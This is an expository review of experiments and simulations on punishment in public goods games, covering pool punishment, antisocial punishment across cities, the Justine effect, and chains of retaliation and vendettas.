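When Ann punishes Dan herself, everyone can see that she did it and may resent her. Under pool punishment, players instead pay into a common fund before the game, and the fund pays for the fines. This also makes it easier to identify second-order free riders, who cooperate but don't contribute to punishment. When punishment is left to individuals and nobody defects, a cooperator who would have punished looks the same as one who would not, but payments to the pool are visible even then. Karl Sigmund and colleagues found in 2010 that pool punishment can displace individual punishment if the pool also fines those who do not pay into it.

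Perc (2012), in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, studied pool punishment on a grid. Punishers contribute to the public good and pay 1 into the pool. Plain cooperators contribute only to the public good, and defectors contribute to neither. The pool fines defectors the full amount and plain cooperators a fraction of it.

Apart from fines and pool payments, punishers and plain cooperators earn the same from a given group, so the strategy that loses less to these wins. If the fine for not paying into the pool is half the fine for defectors, punishers should win once the full fine exceeds 2. In Perc's simulations, plain cooperators eliminated the punishers at a full fine of 1.99, and the punishers eliminated the plain cooperators at 2.01. Defectors survived in both cases. Once the plain cooperators were gone, the pool could cover its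 costs even with defectors occupying up to half the grid.

Perc concludes that second-order free riders threaten the pool more than defectors do. This follows partly from the model's fines, which do not depend on who is nearby. Punishers and plain cooperators therefore cannot coexist, so if plain cooperators survive, nobody is paying into the pool. The fines also do not depend on whether the pool has any money. When plain cooperators are fined only half the full amount, a larger full fine helps them against defectors even after the punishers have died out. A real institution would have to stop fining people when its money ran out, or find another source of funds.

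In Perc's model, nobody can punish people for contributing to the pool, so defectors cannot attack it. García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, allowed all possible strategies, including antisocial ones. Coordinated punishment of defectors could emerge, but coordinated punishment of cooperators could also undermine cooperation. Making punishment more effective can therefore help either cooperators or defectors.

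### Institutions that fine punishers

Authorities sometimes penalise people who punish others on their own initiative, for example because they regard them as vigilantes. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) examines how such penalties affect cooperation. The simulation placed 10,000 agents on a grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. The agents were defectors, plain cooperators, cooperators who punished defectors, or cooperators who rewarded other cooperators. An outside institution could lower the payoff of any chosen type by 1 in every interaction.

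Fining the punishing cooperators pushed cooperation close to zero, lower than it was without any institution. The penalty removed some cooperators directly and removed the fines that had restrained defectors. As in Topaz's model, punishers lost payoff even when they had no defectors to punish, in this case because the institution fined them regardless. An institution that fined only actual acts of punishment might reduce cooperation less, because punishers would lose little where defectors were rare. Nguyen and colleagues did not test that policy.

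Fining only defectors produced the most cooperation of any policy based on fines. Fining both defectors and cooperators who punish produced less, but still more than having no institution. In this model, an authority can suppress private punishment without protecting defectors overall, as long as it punishes defectors itself.

The choice of policy mattered only when private punishments and rewards were strong. With a fee of 0.6 and a fine of 0.4 or 1, cooperation fell to zero whatever the institution did. At a fine of 3, the policies produced clearly different results, but even under the best one the share of cooperators fell to less than a third of its initial level. Rewarding the punishing cooperators raised cooperation, whereas rewarding plain cooperators made little difference or reduced it.

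## Experiments on the punishment of cooperators

Agents in the models punish cooperators because the modellers gave them a strategy for doing so. People in experiments also pay to fine cooperators, and in some cities they do it so often that the option to punish no longer raises contributions. This helps defectors as a group, but a player who fines a cooperator may not intend to protect defectors. The motive is hard to establish because most of the experiments kept players from learning who had punished whom.

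### The same game in 16 cities

In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008) ran the same public goods game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. The endowment, the return on contributions, the fee and the fine matched those in the game played by Ann, Ben, Carla and Dan. Players saw what the others had contributed but never learned who had fined them.

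The cities differed little in how severely players punished those who contributed less than they did, but differed a great deal in antisocial punishment. It made up 6 percent of punishment in Melbourne and 48 percent in Muscat, according to *Justine Effect* (Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues, 2014).

The table gives average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in seven of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
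|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 cities, though the evidence was weak in some. It made no significant difference in the other five, which include Muscat, Riyadh and Athens. Earlier experiments of this kind in the United States and Western Europe had always found an increase.

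Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.90. The same was true of groups within a city. Among groups that began at the same level and punished low contributors equally, each extra point of antisocial punishment was associated with a drop of about 1.3 tokens in the average contribution. Fines were also less effective at getting low contributors to give more in cities where high contributors risked being fined too. A low contributor who expects to lose tokens whether or not he contributes has less reason to start.

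But contributions in these cities were already lower in the first round, before anyone had been fined. Players may have foreseen the antisocial punishment. Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson (2013), in *Homo homini lupus?*, cite a later experiment in which Swiss and Russian participants accurately predicted how much of it there would be. The same attitudes may also have made people both contribute less and punish cooperators more, in which case the correlation exaggerates the damage done by the fines. Sylwester and colleagues add that in 12 of the 16 cities, players who received antisocial punishment did not tend to contribute less afterwards. Players did not know who had fined them, so some may have assumed that the fine came from a more generous player who wanted them to contribute more.

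### Civic norms and the rule of law

Herrmann and colleagues compared the results with two national indicators. One came from a survey that asked people how far they could justify tax evasion, benefit fraud and dodging fares on public transport. The other measured the rule of law through confidence in contracts, the police and the courts. Students punished cooperators more in countries where people tolerated cheating more, and in countries with a weaker rule of law. They punished low contributors more in countries where people disapproved of cheating more strongly.

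These results are suggestive, but they depend on few countries. The regressions treat each group of four as independent evidence, although all groups in a city have the same national scores and the 16 cities lie in only 15 countries. Antisocial punishment also varied with national income, democracy, inequality and the strength of people's ties to their own social group. Sylwester and colleagues point out that these factors are so closely related that it is difficult to tell which of them matter. They favour competition for status as the explanation, and expect it to be fiercer where rank has a large effect on a person's life.

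The definition of antisocial punishment causes a further difficulty, because it covers any fine on someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher. If Carla and Dan both contribute nothing and Carla fines Dan, the fine counts as antisocial even though Dan is a defector. Her fine also counts as antisocial if she contributes 5 tokens and fines someone who contributed 8, perhaps hoping for a larger contribution. National totals of antisocial punishment therefore include some fines that put pressure on defectors.

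### Larger groups

In a group of four, a player has only three possible targets, so it is hard to see which cooperators are most at risk of punishment. Kuběna and colleagues used groups of twelve. Their 118 players received 20 Czech crowns per round, about $1.25, and played six rounds with punishment and six without. The experimenters rematched them after every round so that nobody could respond to another player's past behaviour.

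Low contributors received the most punishment, as usual. Players about a quarter of the way down from the top of the contribution ranking received the least, and the risk rose again for those above them. The highest contributor in a round received an average of 0.31 penalty marks, compared with 0.16 for others above the median. When the highest contribution was far above all the rest, the player who made it received an average of 0.47. Kuběna and colleagues call this rise the Justine effect, after a novel by the Marquis de Sade about a virtuous woman's misfortunes.

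The effect is modest, since the average player received 1.64 marks per round, about five times as many as the highest contributor received. It also may not hold in smaller groups. In most of the 16 cities, players who contributed more received less antisocial punishment.

Kuběna and colleagues classed 25 of the players as malicious punishers, 15 of whom fined the highest contributor at least once. These 25 contributed less than the others, both with and without punishment. But they also fined low contributors, which is odd if they wanted to protect defectors. Of 150 cases, each being one of these players in one round, they fined only low contributors in 56 and both low and high contributors in 42.

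### A public good that depends on the lowest contribution

Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, compared the standard game, in which a defector profits from what others contribute, with a weakest-link game, in which the return depends only on the smallest contribution. They ran both in Valencia, with 60 people in one and 56 in the other. They chose Spain because earlier experiments in southern Europe had found a lot of antisocial punishment.

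Each of four players had 50 units per round. In the standard game, each unit that a player contributed gave every player half a unit. In the weakest-link game, each player received twice the lowest contribution. If everyone contributed everything, each earned 100 units in either game.

Suppose three players contribute 50 and Dan contributes nothing. In the standard game, the three earn 75 each and Dan earns 125, which is 25 more than he would have earned by contributing. In the weakest-link game, the three earn nothing and Dan keeps his 50, which is half of what he would have earned by contributing. He may have contributed nothing because he feared that someone else would do the same.

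Antisocial punishment was common in the standard game but rare in the weakest-link game, where low contributors did not retaliate. Players punished less overall in the weakest-link game, and punishment substantially raised both contributions and earnings. This suggests that people punish cooperators more readily when they have gains from defection to protect. A weakest-link game removes both Carla's reason to protect Dan and her reason to resist fines herself, so the result does not show whose gains people are protecting.

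### Fines of uncertain size

Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak (2022), in *The cost of noise*, varied how predictably spending on punishment reduced the target's payoff. They recruited 320 people from 41 countries to play online in groups of four, which they reshuffled after each round. In the control condition, each unit spent on punishment took 3 units from the target. In the noisiest condition, it took a random amount between 0 and 6, averaging 3.

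Average spending on antisocial punishment rose from 0.42 units in the control condition to 0.93 in the noisiest one. Players also contributed less and punished more often, and their average earnings fell from 10.1 units per round to 5.6. Players started each round with 10 units, so those in the noisiest condition would have earned nearly twice as much if nobody had contributed or punished.

Salahshour and colleagues suggest that random fines seemed unfair and made people angry, though they did not design the experiment to test this. Consistent with their suggestion, players who had lost more to fines in one round punished more in the next, and the increase was about the same against lower contributors as against higher ones. The groups changed every round, so these players could rarely have punished whoever had fined them, and they seem to have taken their anger out on their new group members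 instead.

### Whether second-order punishment deters it

Players may stop fining cooperators if they risk a fine themselves. *Can second-order punishment deter perverse punishment?* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2006) tested this by adding a second punishment stage, with a list showing how much each player had fined low, average and high contributors. Players fined high contributors less once they could be fined for it. But some used the second stage to fine people who had fined low contributors, which wasted money and discouraged useful punishment. Contributions and earnings rose slightly, but not significantly.

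In the experiment reported in the 2004 working paper by Cinyabuguma and colleagues, 128 students at Brown University played 18 rounds. The total spent on first-order fines and lost to them was 44 percent lower than in earlier experiments without a second-order stage. This comparison is not ideal, because the earlier experiments were run separately and lasted 10 or 20 rounds. Fines against the highest contributors declined as the game went on and had stopped by the last round.

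When students saw the list for their own group, each dollar taken from a high contributor drew 17 to 19 cents of second-order fines, compared with 6 or 7 cents for a dollar taken from a low contributor. So students punished attacks on cooperators more heavily, but they also fined people whose punishment was justified. Students who had not punished anyone were fined the least, contrary to metanorm theory.

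In another version, the list covered all 16 people in the session without showing who belonged to which group. A student who wanted to retaliate against one punisher might then have had to fine several people to be sure of including the right one. Second-order fines were much lighter in this version, and fines against the highest contributors became even rarer.

Groups can also forbid the punishment of cooperators. In *Can Endogenously Chosen Institutions Mitigate the Free-Rider Problem and Reduce Perverse Punishment?* (Ertan, Page and Putterman, 2005), players voted on whom they could punish. No group ever allowed fines against high contributors, and most eventually allowed them against low contributors. Players who like to fine cooperators were apparently too few to win a vote. A minority of groups never allowed any punishment, which protected their defectors whether or not the members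 intended it.

### Competing explanations

The main explanations for fines on cooperators make different predictions about the target, the timing and the punisher.

| Explanation | Likely target | Timing | Likely punisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal revenge | Whoever fined the punisher, or a likely suspect | After the punisher has lost money to a fine | A player who was fined |
| Rivalry over earnings | Players who earn about as much as the punisher or more | Any round in which a fine takes more than its fee | Anyone who cares about rank |
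| Dislike of those who make others look bad | The most generous player, even one who never punishes | When one contribution stands out | A low contributor |
| Error | Anyone | Mostly in early rounds | Anyone, especially a beginner |
| Protection of others | A player who fined a defector, or seems likely to | After a defector has been fined, or before an expected fine | Possibly someone whom nobody has fined |

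Revenge is the best-supported explanation for the punishment of cooperators. In the data from the 16 cities, players who had lost more to fines in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next. Herrmann and colleagues found clear evidence of this in seven cities and weaker evidence in two more. In two of their earlier experiments, Cinyabuguma and colleagues attribute 70 and 73 percent of the money taken from the highest contributors to players who had been fined in the previous round. These percentages probably overstate the role of revenge, because defectors are fined often and some would have punished a cooperator anyway.

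The results of Fehr and Gächter's first experiment are also partly consistent with revenge. When groups stayed together, 32 percent of punishment points went to the highest contributor, compared with 8.5 percent when groups changed every round. But the share was 12.5 percent when no two players ever met twice. Revenge should have been least common there, so some of this punishment must have had another cause.

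Rivalry explains less of the punishment of cooperators than it might seem to. At the usual rates, a punishment point against Ann costs Carla 1 token and Ann 3. Carla gains 2 on Ann but loses 1 relative to Ben and Dan. If she buys a point against each of the other three, all four lose 3 and their relative positions stay the same. She can therefore gain on one rival but not on the group as a whole. A defector is already far ahead of the contributors, so one who wants to earn more than everyone else should punish other defectors.

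Some results suggest that rivalry motivates antisocial punishment. Sylwester and colleagues report that in the experiment by Falk and colleagues, antisocial punishment disappeared when the fine was no larger than the fee. But Egas and Riedl found that it still made up 13 percent of punishments when the fee was three times the fine. Rivalry doesn't explain those punishments, because a player who pays 3 tokens to take 1 from someone else ends up worse off relative to that person.

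One would expect the Justine effect if people resent those who make them look selfish. Sylwester and colleagues also describe an experiment in which participants voted to expel members who gave a lot and took little, as well as those who gave too little. An experiment with reprimands gives this explanation less support. Players could express disapproval without affecting anyone's earnings, and they reprimanded low contributors but not high ones, although anyone who merely disliked generous people could have reprimanded them at no cost.

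Mistakes probably account for a few of the fines. Salahshour and colleagues found that antisocial punishment declined over the rounds, as it should if players were learning the game. But mistakes alone would not make people more likely to fine a cooperator after losing money themselves.

Protection of defectors could have contributed to the totals, since Carla might fine high contributors to deter the people most likely to punish. But in most of these experiments she never learned about a fine against Dan, so she could not have responded to it. Many players also fined low and high contributors alike, which is a poor way to protect defectors.

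### How to recognise protection

Suppose Ann fines Dan for defecting, and Carla then fines Ann. Nobody has fined Carla, so she has no fine of her own to avenge. Among the explanations in the table, only protection predicts that she will fine Ann because of what Ann did to Dan. But a single case proves little, because Carla might have fined Ann even if Ann had not fined Dan, so an experiment would need several comparisons.

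- Carla should fine Ann more often than she fines an equally generous player with the same earnings who punished nobody. Otherwise she may resent generosity or want to overtake a rival.
- She should fine people who punish defectors more often than people who punish cooperators. Otherwise she may dislike punishment in general.
- Nobody should have fined her in earlier rounds either, since she may be settling an old score.
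- The pattern should persist once she has learned the game, which makes a mistake unlikely.

Carla may be protecting Dan for her own sake or for his, and the last round could help to separate these motives. Deterring Ann is no longer useful then because no rounds follow, so if Carla still fines her, that would suggest anger or concern for Dan.

Such a test requires players to see who fined whom and to be able to respond to fines against others. In most of the experiments above, players could not see who fined whom. In an experiment by Nikiforakis, as Denant-Boemont and colleagues describe it, players could fine only those who had fined them, so they could not respond to fines against others.

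Cinyabuguma and colleagues come closer to testing whether players protect defectors. In their second-order stage, low contributors were more likely than others to fine people who had punished low contributors, especially if they had themselves been fined for contributing little. Much of this looks like revenge. Low contributors who had not been fined may have been protecting others, but players could not see whom each person had fined.

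In an experiment by Kamei and colleagues, observers sometimes fined one another for being strict with a defector. This could not have been revenge, because nobody had fined them before they decided. But some observers may have thought the punishment excessive, and none had a stake in the dilemma, so their decisions are weak evidence of whether one defector would protect another.

The best data probably come from two versions of the experiment by Denant-Boemont and colleagues. In one, players saw every fine before a second punishment stage. In the other, they saw only the fines against other people, so they could not be sure who had fined them. Players who had punished others more than average received slightly more punishment in the first version, though the evidence was weak. In the second version, they received significantly less. The second result looks more like approval of punishers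 than protection of their targets.

These averages combine players who had punished defectors with those who had punished cooperators. A new analysis could separate the two and include only responses from players who had not been fined. But each version had just six groups of four, so there may be too few such cases to give a clear answer.

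## How one punishment leads to a chain of retaliation

Carla's fine against Ann may lead to more fines. Ann may fine Carla in return, Dan may take Carla's side, and Ben may fine either of them for going too far. In a retaliation chain like this, players punish each other for earlier punishments rather than for new defections. In some experiments, players exchange fines until the rounds run out. In others, they hardly ever retaliate, apparently because potential punishers expect retaliation and leave defectors alone.

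### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose each punishment provokes *m* further punishments on average. The first leads to *m* replies, those lead to *m*² more, and so on. As long as *m* is below 1, the expected total, including the first punishment, is

1 + *m* + *m*² + … = 1/(1 − *m*).

With a fee of 1 and a fine of 3, each punishment point destroys 4 tokens. The table shows the expected damage from a chain in which every punishment is a single point.

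| Replies per punishment (*m*) | Expected punishments | Tokens destroyed | Tokens destroyed if the game allows only one round of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 5.3 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 20 | 7.2 |

If *m* is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit, and the chain ends only by luck or when the players run out of money or time. The last column is useful for interpreting experiments because many allow only one round of replies. In these games, the damage at an *m* of 0.8 looks only slightly worse than at 0.5.

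Allies can raise *m* considerably. In an invented example, the target of a punishment retaliates with a probability of 0.4. If the target has no allies, *m* is 0.4 and the expected loss is 6.7 tokens. If the target has two allies who each retaliate with a probability of 0.2, *m* rises to 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8 and the expected loss triples to 20 tokens.

Even at an *m* of 0.8, 38 percent of punishments in this illustration provoke no reply. Chains of five or more punishments make up about 28 percent of all chains but cause about 74 percent of the damage. An experiment with only a few groups could easily miss most of these longer chains.

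Whether the first punishment is worth the risk of a chain depends on what it achieves. When Ann buys four points against Dan, the two of them lose 16 tokens. If Dan then contributes his 20 tokens each round, the group gains a net 12 tokens per round and recovers the loss within two rounds. If the replies are as large as the original punishment, the expected loss is 32 tokens at an *m* of 0.5, which takes three rounds to recover, and 80 tokens at an *m* of 0.8, which takes seven. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that Dan keeps contributing during the feud.

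The formula also treats *m* as fixed. In practice, people are more likely to answer some punishments than others.

### What sets off a vendetta

*I Dare You to Punish Me* (Fehl, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2012) provides the most detailed evidence on how chains start. In its public goods game, 96 students in Germany and Austria formed groups of four, and each either contributed €1 or kept it. Five rounds of punishment followed, at the usual ratio of fee to fine. After each round, everyone saw who had punished whom and by how much. The students played this sequence three times and never met the same person twice. Nobody told them in advance how many punishment rounds there would be.

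Fehl and colleagues called an exchange a vendetta if one player punished another, the second retaliated, and the first then punished again. They counted 71 vendettas in 72 groups. On average, a vendetta lasted 3.9 of the five rounds.

The risk of a vendetta varied greatly with who punished whom first. When a contributor punished a non-contributor, a vendetta followed in only 23 percent of 106 cases. In the other 68 cases, a non-contributor had punished a contributor or both players had behaved the same way, and a vendetta followed about half the time. These 68 doubtful punishments led to about 34 vendettas, more than the roughly 24 that followed the 106 justified ones. Defectors often seem to accept that they deserve a fine. The difference may also partly reflect who was involved, since someone who punishes a contributor for no good reason may also be inclined to keep a quarrel going.

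Once punishment began, the players' contributions became a weaker predictor of whom they punished, and the previous round's fines became important. The more points players were fined, the more they fined others in return. A harsh first punishment therefore takes away many points itself and also risks larger losses in the retaliation that follows.

In 46 percent of the vendettas, the players were still punishing each other in the last round, so the average vendetta would probably have lasted longer with more rounds. A non-contributor stopped first in 30 percent of the vendettas and a contributor in 24 percent.

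Some players put off their revenge, so a pause in retaliation does not always mean that a feud is over. In the second and third games, when the students could guess that the fifth round would be the last, ten of the 96 spent heavily in that round, between €0.85 and €0.91 each on average. Much of this was revenge for fines they had received in the first three rounds. By waiting, they made sure that nobody could retaliate.

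Players who took part in vendettas earned an average of €10.44, compared with €17.05 for those who never did. Even so, the share of students who contributed rose from 48 percent in the first game to 72 percent in the third. The experiment had no comparison group in which nobody could retaliate, so it cannot show whether contributions would have risen faster without vendettas.

A separate group of 42 students played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs, again with five rounds of punishment. There were only 12 vendettas in 105 pairings. Fehl and colleagues suggest that punishment suits groups better than pairs, because someone with a single partner can respond to defection by defecting, without hurting bystanders. But the partners in this experiment never met again, so nobody could have done that. The small number of vendettas also has simpler explanations. About four in five of these students cooperated,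 so they had fewer defectors to punish. And the smallest possible punishment cost €0.50 instead of €0.10, which ruled out the mild fines that might have started a quarrel.

### Anger and calculation

Why people retaliate affects how a chain of retaliation ends. Players who retaliate as a deterrent should stop when no later rounds remain, whereas angry players may wait until the last round to retaliate.

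Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, looked for players' motives in their conversations. Their 336 participants at the University of York played 15 rounds of the four-player game, and half of them could also punish one another, with a fee of 1 and a fine of 3. Punished players could then punish their punisher back once. In some groups, each of the four players was a team of three students who discussed every decision in an electronic chat before voting on it.

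Two coders read the chats and noted the reasons the teams gave. The only reason that predicted counter-punishment was an emotional one, such as wanting to get back at the other team. Kamei and Tabero conclude that emotion alone drove the retaliation. This conclusion may be too strong, since the analysis covered only the reasons on which the coders agreed well enough, and a team could have had a strategic reason without typing it. The game also gave teams little strategic reason to retaliate, because their labels changed every round and they could not build a reputation that would deter later punishment.

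Unlike those in the vendetta experiment, the targets did not treat justified punishment more leniently. Punishers lost an average of 1.9 points to retaliation when they had punished a below-average contributor and 2.6 when they had punished someone else, a difference that was not statistically significant. In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, Nikiforakis (2008) attributes retaliation partly to strategy and partly to a desire to return punishment in kind.

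### How the fear of revenge protects defectors

Nikiforakis tested whether punishment still raises contributions when the players being punished can punish in return. Players retaliated against only about a quarter of the punishments, but cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, contributions declined, and the groups earned less than they did without any punishment.

*Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, a draft by Nikiforakis (2004), describes early sessions at Royal Holloway in which 36 students changed groups every round. They played ten rounds without punishment and ten with a punishment stage followed by a counter-punishment stage. Only players who had been punished could counter-punish, and only against those who had punished them. This rule prevented players from saving a first punishment for the final stage, when no one could retaliate, and prevented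 allies from joining in.

The students punished one another 136 times out of a possible 1,080, and the punished student retaliated about a quarter of the time. Just over half of the retaliations matched the number of points received, and 13 percent exceeded it. Even if the rules had let chains continue, they would have been short, because a retaliation rate of a quarter gives an average of only 1.33 punishments per chain, including the first.

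The effect on contributions was larger than such short chains would suggest. In the last round, students contributed an average of 3.1 tokens when targets could reply, compared with 1.8 when there was no punishment and 9.3 in a control session where targets could not reply. The averages over all ten rounds are less stark. Nikiforakis reports that punishment with replies raised contributions by 5 percent, but his figures for the three sessions imply an increase of about 40 percent, from 3.6 tokens to 5.0. Punishment without replies raised contributions by 51 percent in the control session. The argument that retaliation cancels the benefit of punishment therefore depends more on the downward trend in contributions than on the overall average.

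Kamei and Putterman ran a similar game at Brown University for *In Broad Daylight* (2015). Players earned an average of 23.5 tokens per round when targets could retaliate against their punishers, and 26.6 when they could not. Retaliation itself cost the average player only about 0.5 tokens per round. But players also contributed 4.2 fewer tokens, and each token contributed would have raised average earnings by 0.6, so lower contributions explain about 2.5 of the 3.1 tokens lost. The difference between the two versions was borderline statistically significant, but the proportions suggest that retaliation does most of its harm by reducing cooperation.

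This protects Dan as long as he is willing to retaliate, or seems willing, and he may never have to pay the fee.

The same thing seems to happen when players can continue a feud for as long as they like. In *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds*, Nikiforakis and Engelmann (2011) let players determine the number of punishment stages. According to Fehl and colleagues, anyone who had punished in one stage and still had money could punish again in the next. Only about 7 percent of groups went through enough stages for a vendetta to be possible. There were 0.03 vendettas per group, compared with about one per group in the experiment with five fixed rounds. Nikiforakis and Engelmann conclude that people recognise the threat of a feud and choose strategies that prevent one.

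The simplest way to avoid retaliation is not to punish. Another is to punish so heavily that the target cannot retaliate, and Kamei and Putterman report that experiments on feuds have produced heavy pre-emptive first strikes of this kind. Suppose Dan has 44 tokens after defecting and must pay for any punishment out of that round's earnings. Ann can leave him with nothing to spend by buying 15 punishment points against him. This costs her 15 tokens instead of the 4 that would have cancelled his gain from defecting, and his friends can still retaliate.

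The rules probably account for much of the difference in the number of vendettas. In the experiment by Nikiforakis and Engelmann, a player could spend all of his remaining money on one punishment, so starting a fight was dangerous. In the experiment with five fixed rounds, a player could spend at most €1 per round on punishing any one target. Few vendettas can therefore mean that people are peaceful or that they are too afraid of retaliation to punish anybody.

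### Five chances to punish in every round

Denant-Boemont and colleagues combined open information with several rounds of punishment. They ran five versions of the game with 120 students in Rennes, who stayed in the same groups for 20 rounds. The fines were percentages of earnings, as in Fehr and Gächter's first experiment. Average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were as follows.

| Punishment stages per round | What players saw before punishing again | Average contribution |
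|---|---|---|
| One | No further stage | 15.5 |
| Two | Only fines against other people | 16.2 |
| Two | Only fines against themselves | 7.2 |
| Two | All fines | 10.6 |
| Five | All fines so far | 9.9 |

When players could identify only those who had fined them, they contributed less than half as much as with a single punishment stage. They also used less first-order punishment. With a single stage, each player assigned an average of 1.5 points per round. In the three versions with two stages, each assigned between 0.5 and 0.7 points in the first stage and about one point in total.

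Retaliation also discouraged generous players directly. In the version where players saw only the fines against themselves, each point an above-average contributor received in the second punishment stage was associated with a drop of about 0.8 tokens in that player's next contribution. There was no such drop when everyone could see all the fines.

With five stages, players assigned 1.6 points each in the first stage and 0.5 in the second, which would suggest an *m* of about one third. At that rate, punishment would have fallen to around 0.02 points per player by the fifth stage. Instead, players assigned 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 points in the last three stages. The total of 4.1 points per round was more than two and a half times the total with a single stage. Since each point took 10 percent of the target's earnings from contributions, players lost roughly two fifths of those earnings to fines, and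 they also paid fees for the points they assigned. They finished with less than the 20 tokens each would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

The rise in the later stages may not mean that each punishment provoked more replies than the last. The fee per point increased with the number of points bought, so it was cheaper to spread points over several stages. Players may also have waited for the final stage, as some did in the vendetta experiment, because nobody could reply to a final-stage punishment in the same round. The later stages therefore include an unknown number of delayed punishments for defection. They still show that extra opportunities to punish can be very expensive, whatever people use them for.

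### Allies and rival ideas of fairness

The chains in these experiments mostly ran between two people, but outside the laboratory, families and friends take part. In a study of nineteenth-century Corsica, the sociologist Roger Gould described revenge as a display of solidarity as well as a punishment. A brother who joins a feud shows outsiders that anyone who attacks one member of the family will have to deal with all of them.

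Such a display makes a first punishment riskier. Suppose Ann expects to pay 4 tokens to punish Dan and to gain 8 from one round of his contributions, which leaves her 4 tokens ahead. If there is a 0.4 probability that Dan retaliates with two points, her expected loss from retaliation is 2.4 tokens, and punishing him is still worthwhile. If two allies each have a 0.2 probability of doing the same, her expected loss rises to 4.8 tokens and she does better to leave him alone, so the allies protect Dan without acting. But if Ann misjudges their loyalty, or is too angry to care, and punishes him anyway, the same allies make the resulting chain longer.

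Revenge can also spread to new targets. Fehl and colleagues mention Japanese macaques, which sometimes respond to an attack by attacking the aggressor's relatives. When a feud spreads to relatives, more people have a fine of their own to avenge. Fehl and colleagues also note that vendettas may restrain conflict, because customs about who may avenge what can keep it from escalating fully. In the formula, *m* stays low if custom permits only the victim to retaliate, and rises if custom obliges every cousin to do so.

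Nicklisch and Wolff (2010) asked uninvolved people to judge punishments in a multi-stage public goods game. These bystanders mostly applied the norm that everyone should contribute fully, but they also favoured retaliation when a punishment had been harsh. A player who fines a defector heavily could therefore lose the sympathy of people who had agreed that the defector deserved a fine. However, bystanders who approve of retaliation may not pay to carry it out. Kamei and Putterman found little sign of players punishing anyone for fines aimed at other players.

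People may also disagree about who the defector is. Suppose Ann receives 30 tokens per round and Dan 10, and each contributes half. Dan thinks he has done his share, since both gave the same proportion. Ann thinks both should give the same amount, so she fines him for contributing 5 tokens when she contributed 15. Dan sees this as an attack on a cooperator and fines her back. Ann sees his fine as revenge by a defector who deserved to be punished, so she fines him again.

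Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening studied normative conflict, or disagreement about what is fair, in a 2012 experiment on feuds. Kamei and Putterman group it with studies of how feuds destroy resources and how the risk of a feud can make first punishments rarer or more severe. The vendetta experiment also suggests that normative conflict feeds feuds, since punishments between players who had behaved alike led to vendettas much more often than punishments of non-contributors by contributors. In the standard public goods game, everyone has the same endowment and return, so players have little reason to disagree about what is fair. The game may therefore understate how easily punishment turns into a feud among people with unequal means.

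### When fuller information helps

Despite these results, Kamei and Putterman argue that the possibility of retaliation need not undermine cooperation. They suspected that the earlier designs had encouraged the worst kind of retaliation by showing players only the fines against themselves and then giving them a stage in which the only possible action was to retaliate. In their experiment, 324 participants at Brown University played 15 rounds in fixed groups of four, with a fee of 1 and a fine of 3.

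| Fines that players could see | Separate stage for replies | Reminders of earlier rounds | Average contribution | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with changing labels | No | No | 14.5 | 26.6 |
| Those against themselves | No | Last round only | 16.5 | 28.0 |
| Those against themselves | Yes | No | 10.3 | 23.5 |
| Those against themselves | Yes | Yes | 13.7 | 26.6 |
| None, with fixed labels | No | No | 14.0 | 25.5 |
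| Everyone's | No | Yes | 16.7 | 28.3 |
| Everyone's | Yes | No | 14.9 | 26.4 |
| Everyone's | Yes | Yes | 18.3 | 29.5 |

The players who saw everyone's fines also kept the same labels throughout and could punish anyone. In the last version, where they had a separate stage for replies and were reminded how each person had behaved, they contributed significantly more than players who could not see any fines. They also spent and lost less on punishment, about 1.5 tokens per round compared with 2.9, but this difference was not significant. Fu and colleagues reached a similarly favourable conclusion in 2017.

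Players still retaliated in this version, but against different targets, which protected cooperators. They retaliated against only 5.6 percent of punishments of someone who had contributed less than the punisher. For each point of punishment, they hit back about 15 times as hard at those who had punished a higher contributor as at those who had punished a lower one. When players saw only the fines against themselves and had no reminders, retaliation protected defectors instead, because players hit back somewhat less hard at antisocial punishers than at justified ones.

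Kamei and Putterman suspect that people who see all of the group's punishments learn which ones the others regard as legitimate. A defector who sees three players fine every low contributor may conclude that he has broken a rule, whereas one who sees only the fine against himself may take it personally. They did not test this directly. The players with full information also had fixed labels and a wider choice of targets, so the information may not explain their behavior by itself. The most successful version had only nine groups, so a few unusually cooperative ones could have made a large difference.

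Reminders also made it harder to hide punishment in the final stage. When players could see everyone's fines but had no reminders, nobody learned who had punished whom in that stage. Players took advantage of this by waiting to punish, and punishment in the final stage cost more than twice as much as in the stage before it. With reminders, the next round's screen could reveal a late punishment, and most punishment took place in the earlier stage.

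The other important difference is whether people return to the common task before they retaliate. When players saw only the fines against themselves, they contributed an average of 6.2 tokens more if they had to make their next contribution before retaliating than if they could retaliate immediately. Waiting gives people time to calm down, and it lets a defector show that he has started to contribute. It also makes revenge harder to recognise, because a fine in the next round might be for the latest contribution instead of an earlier punishment.

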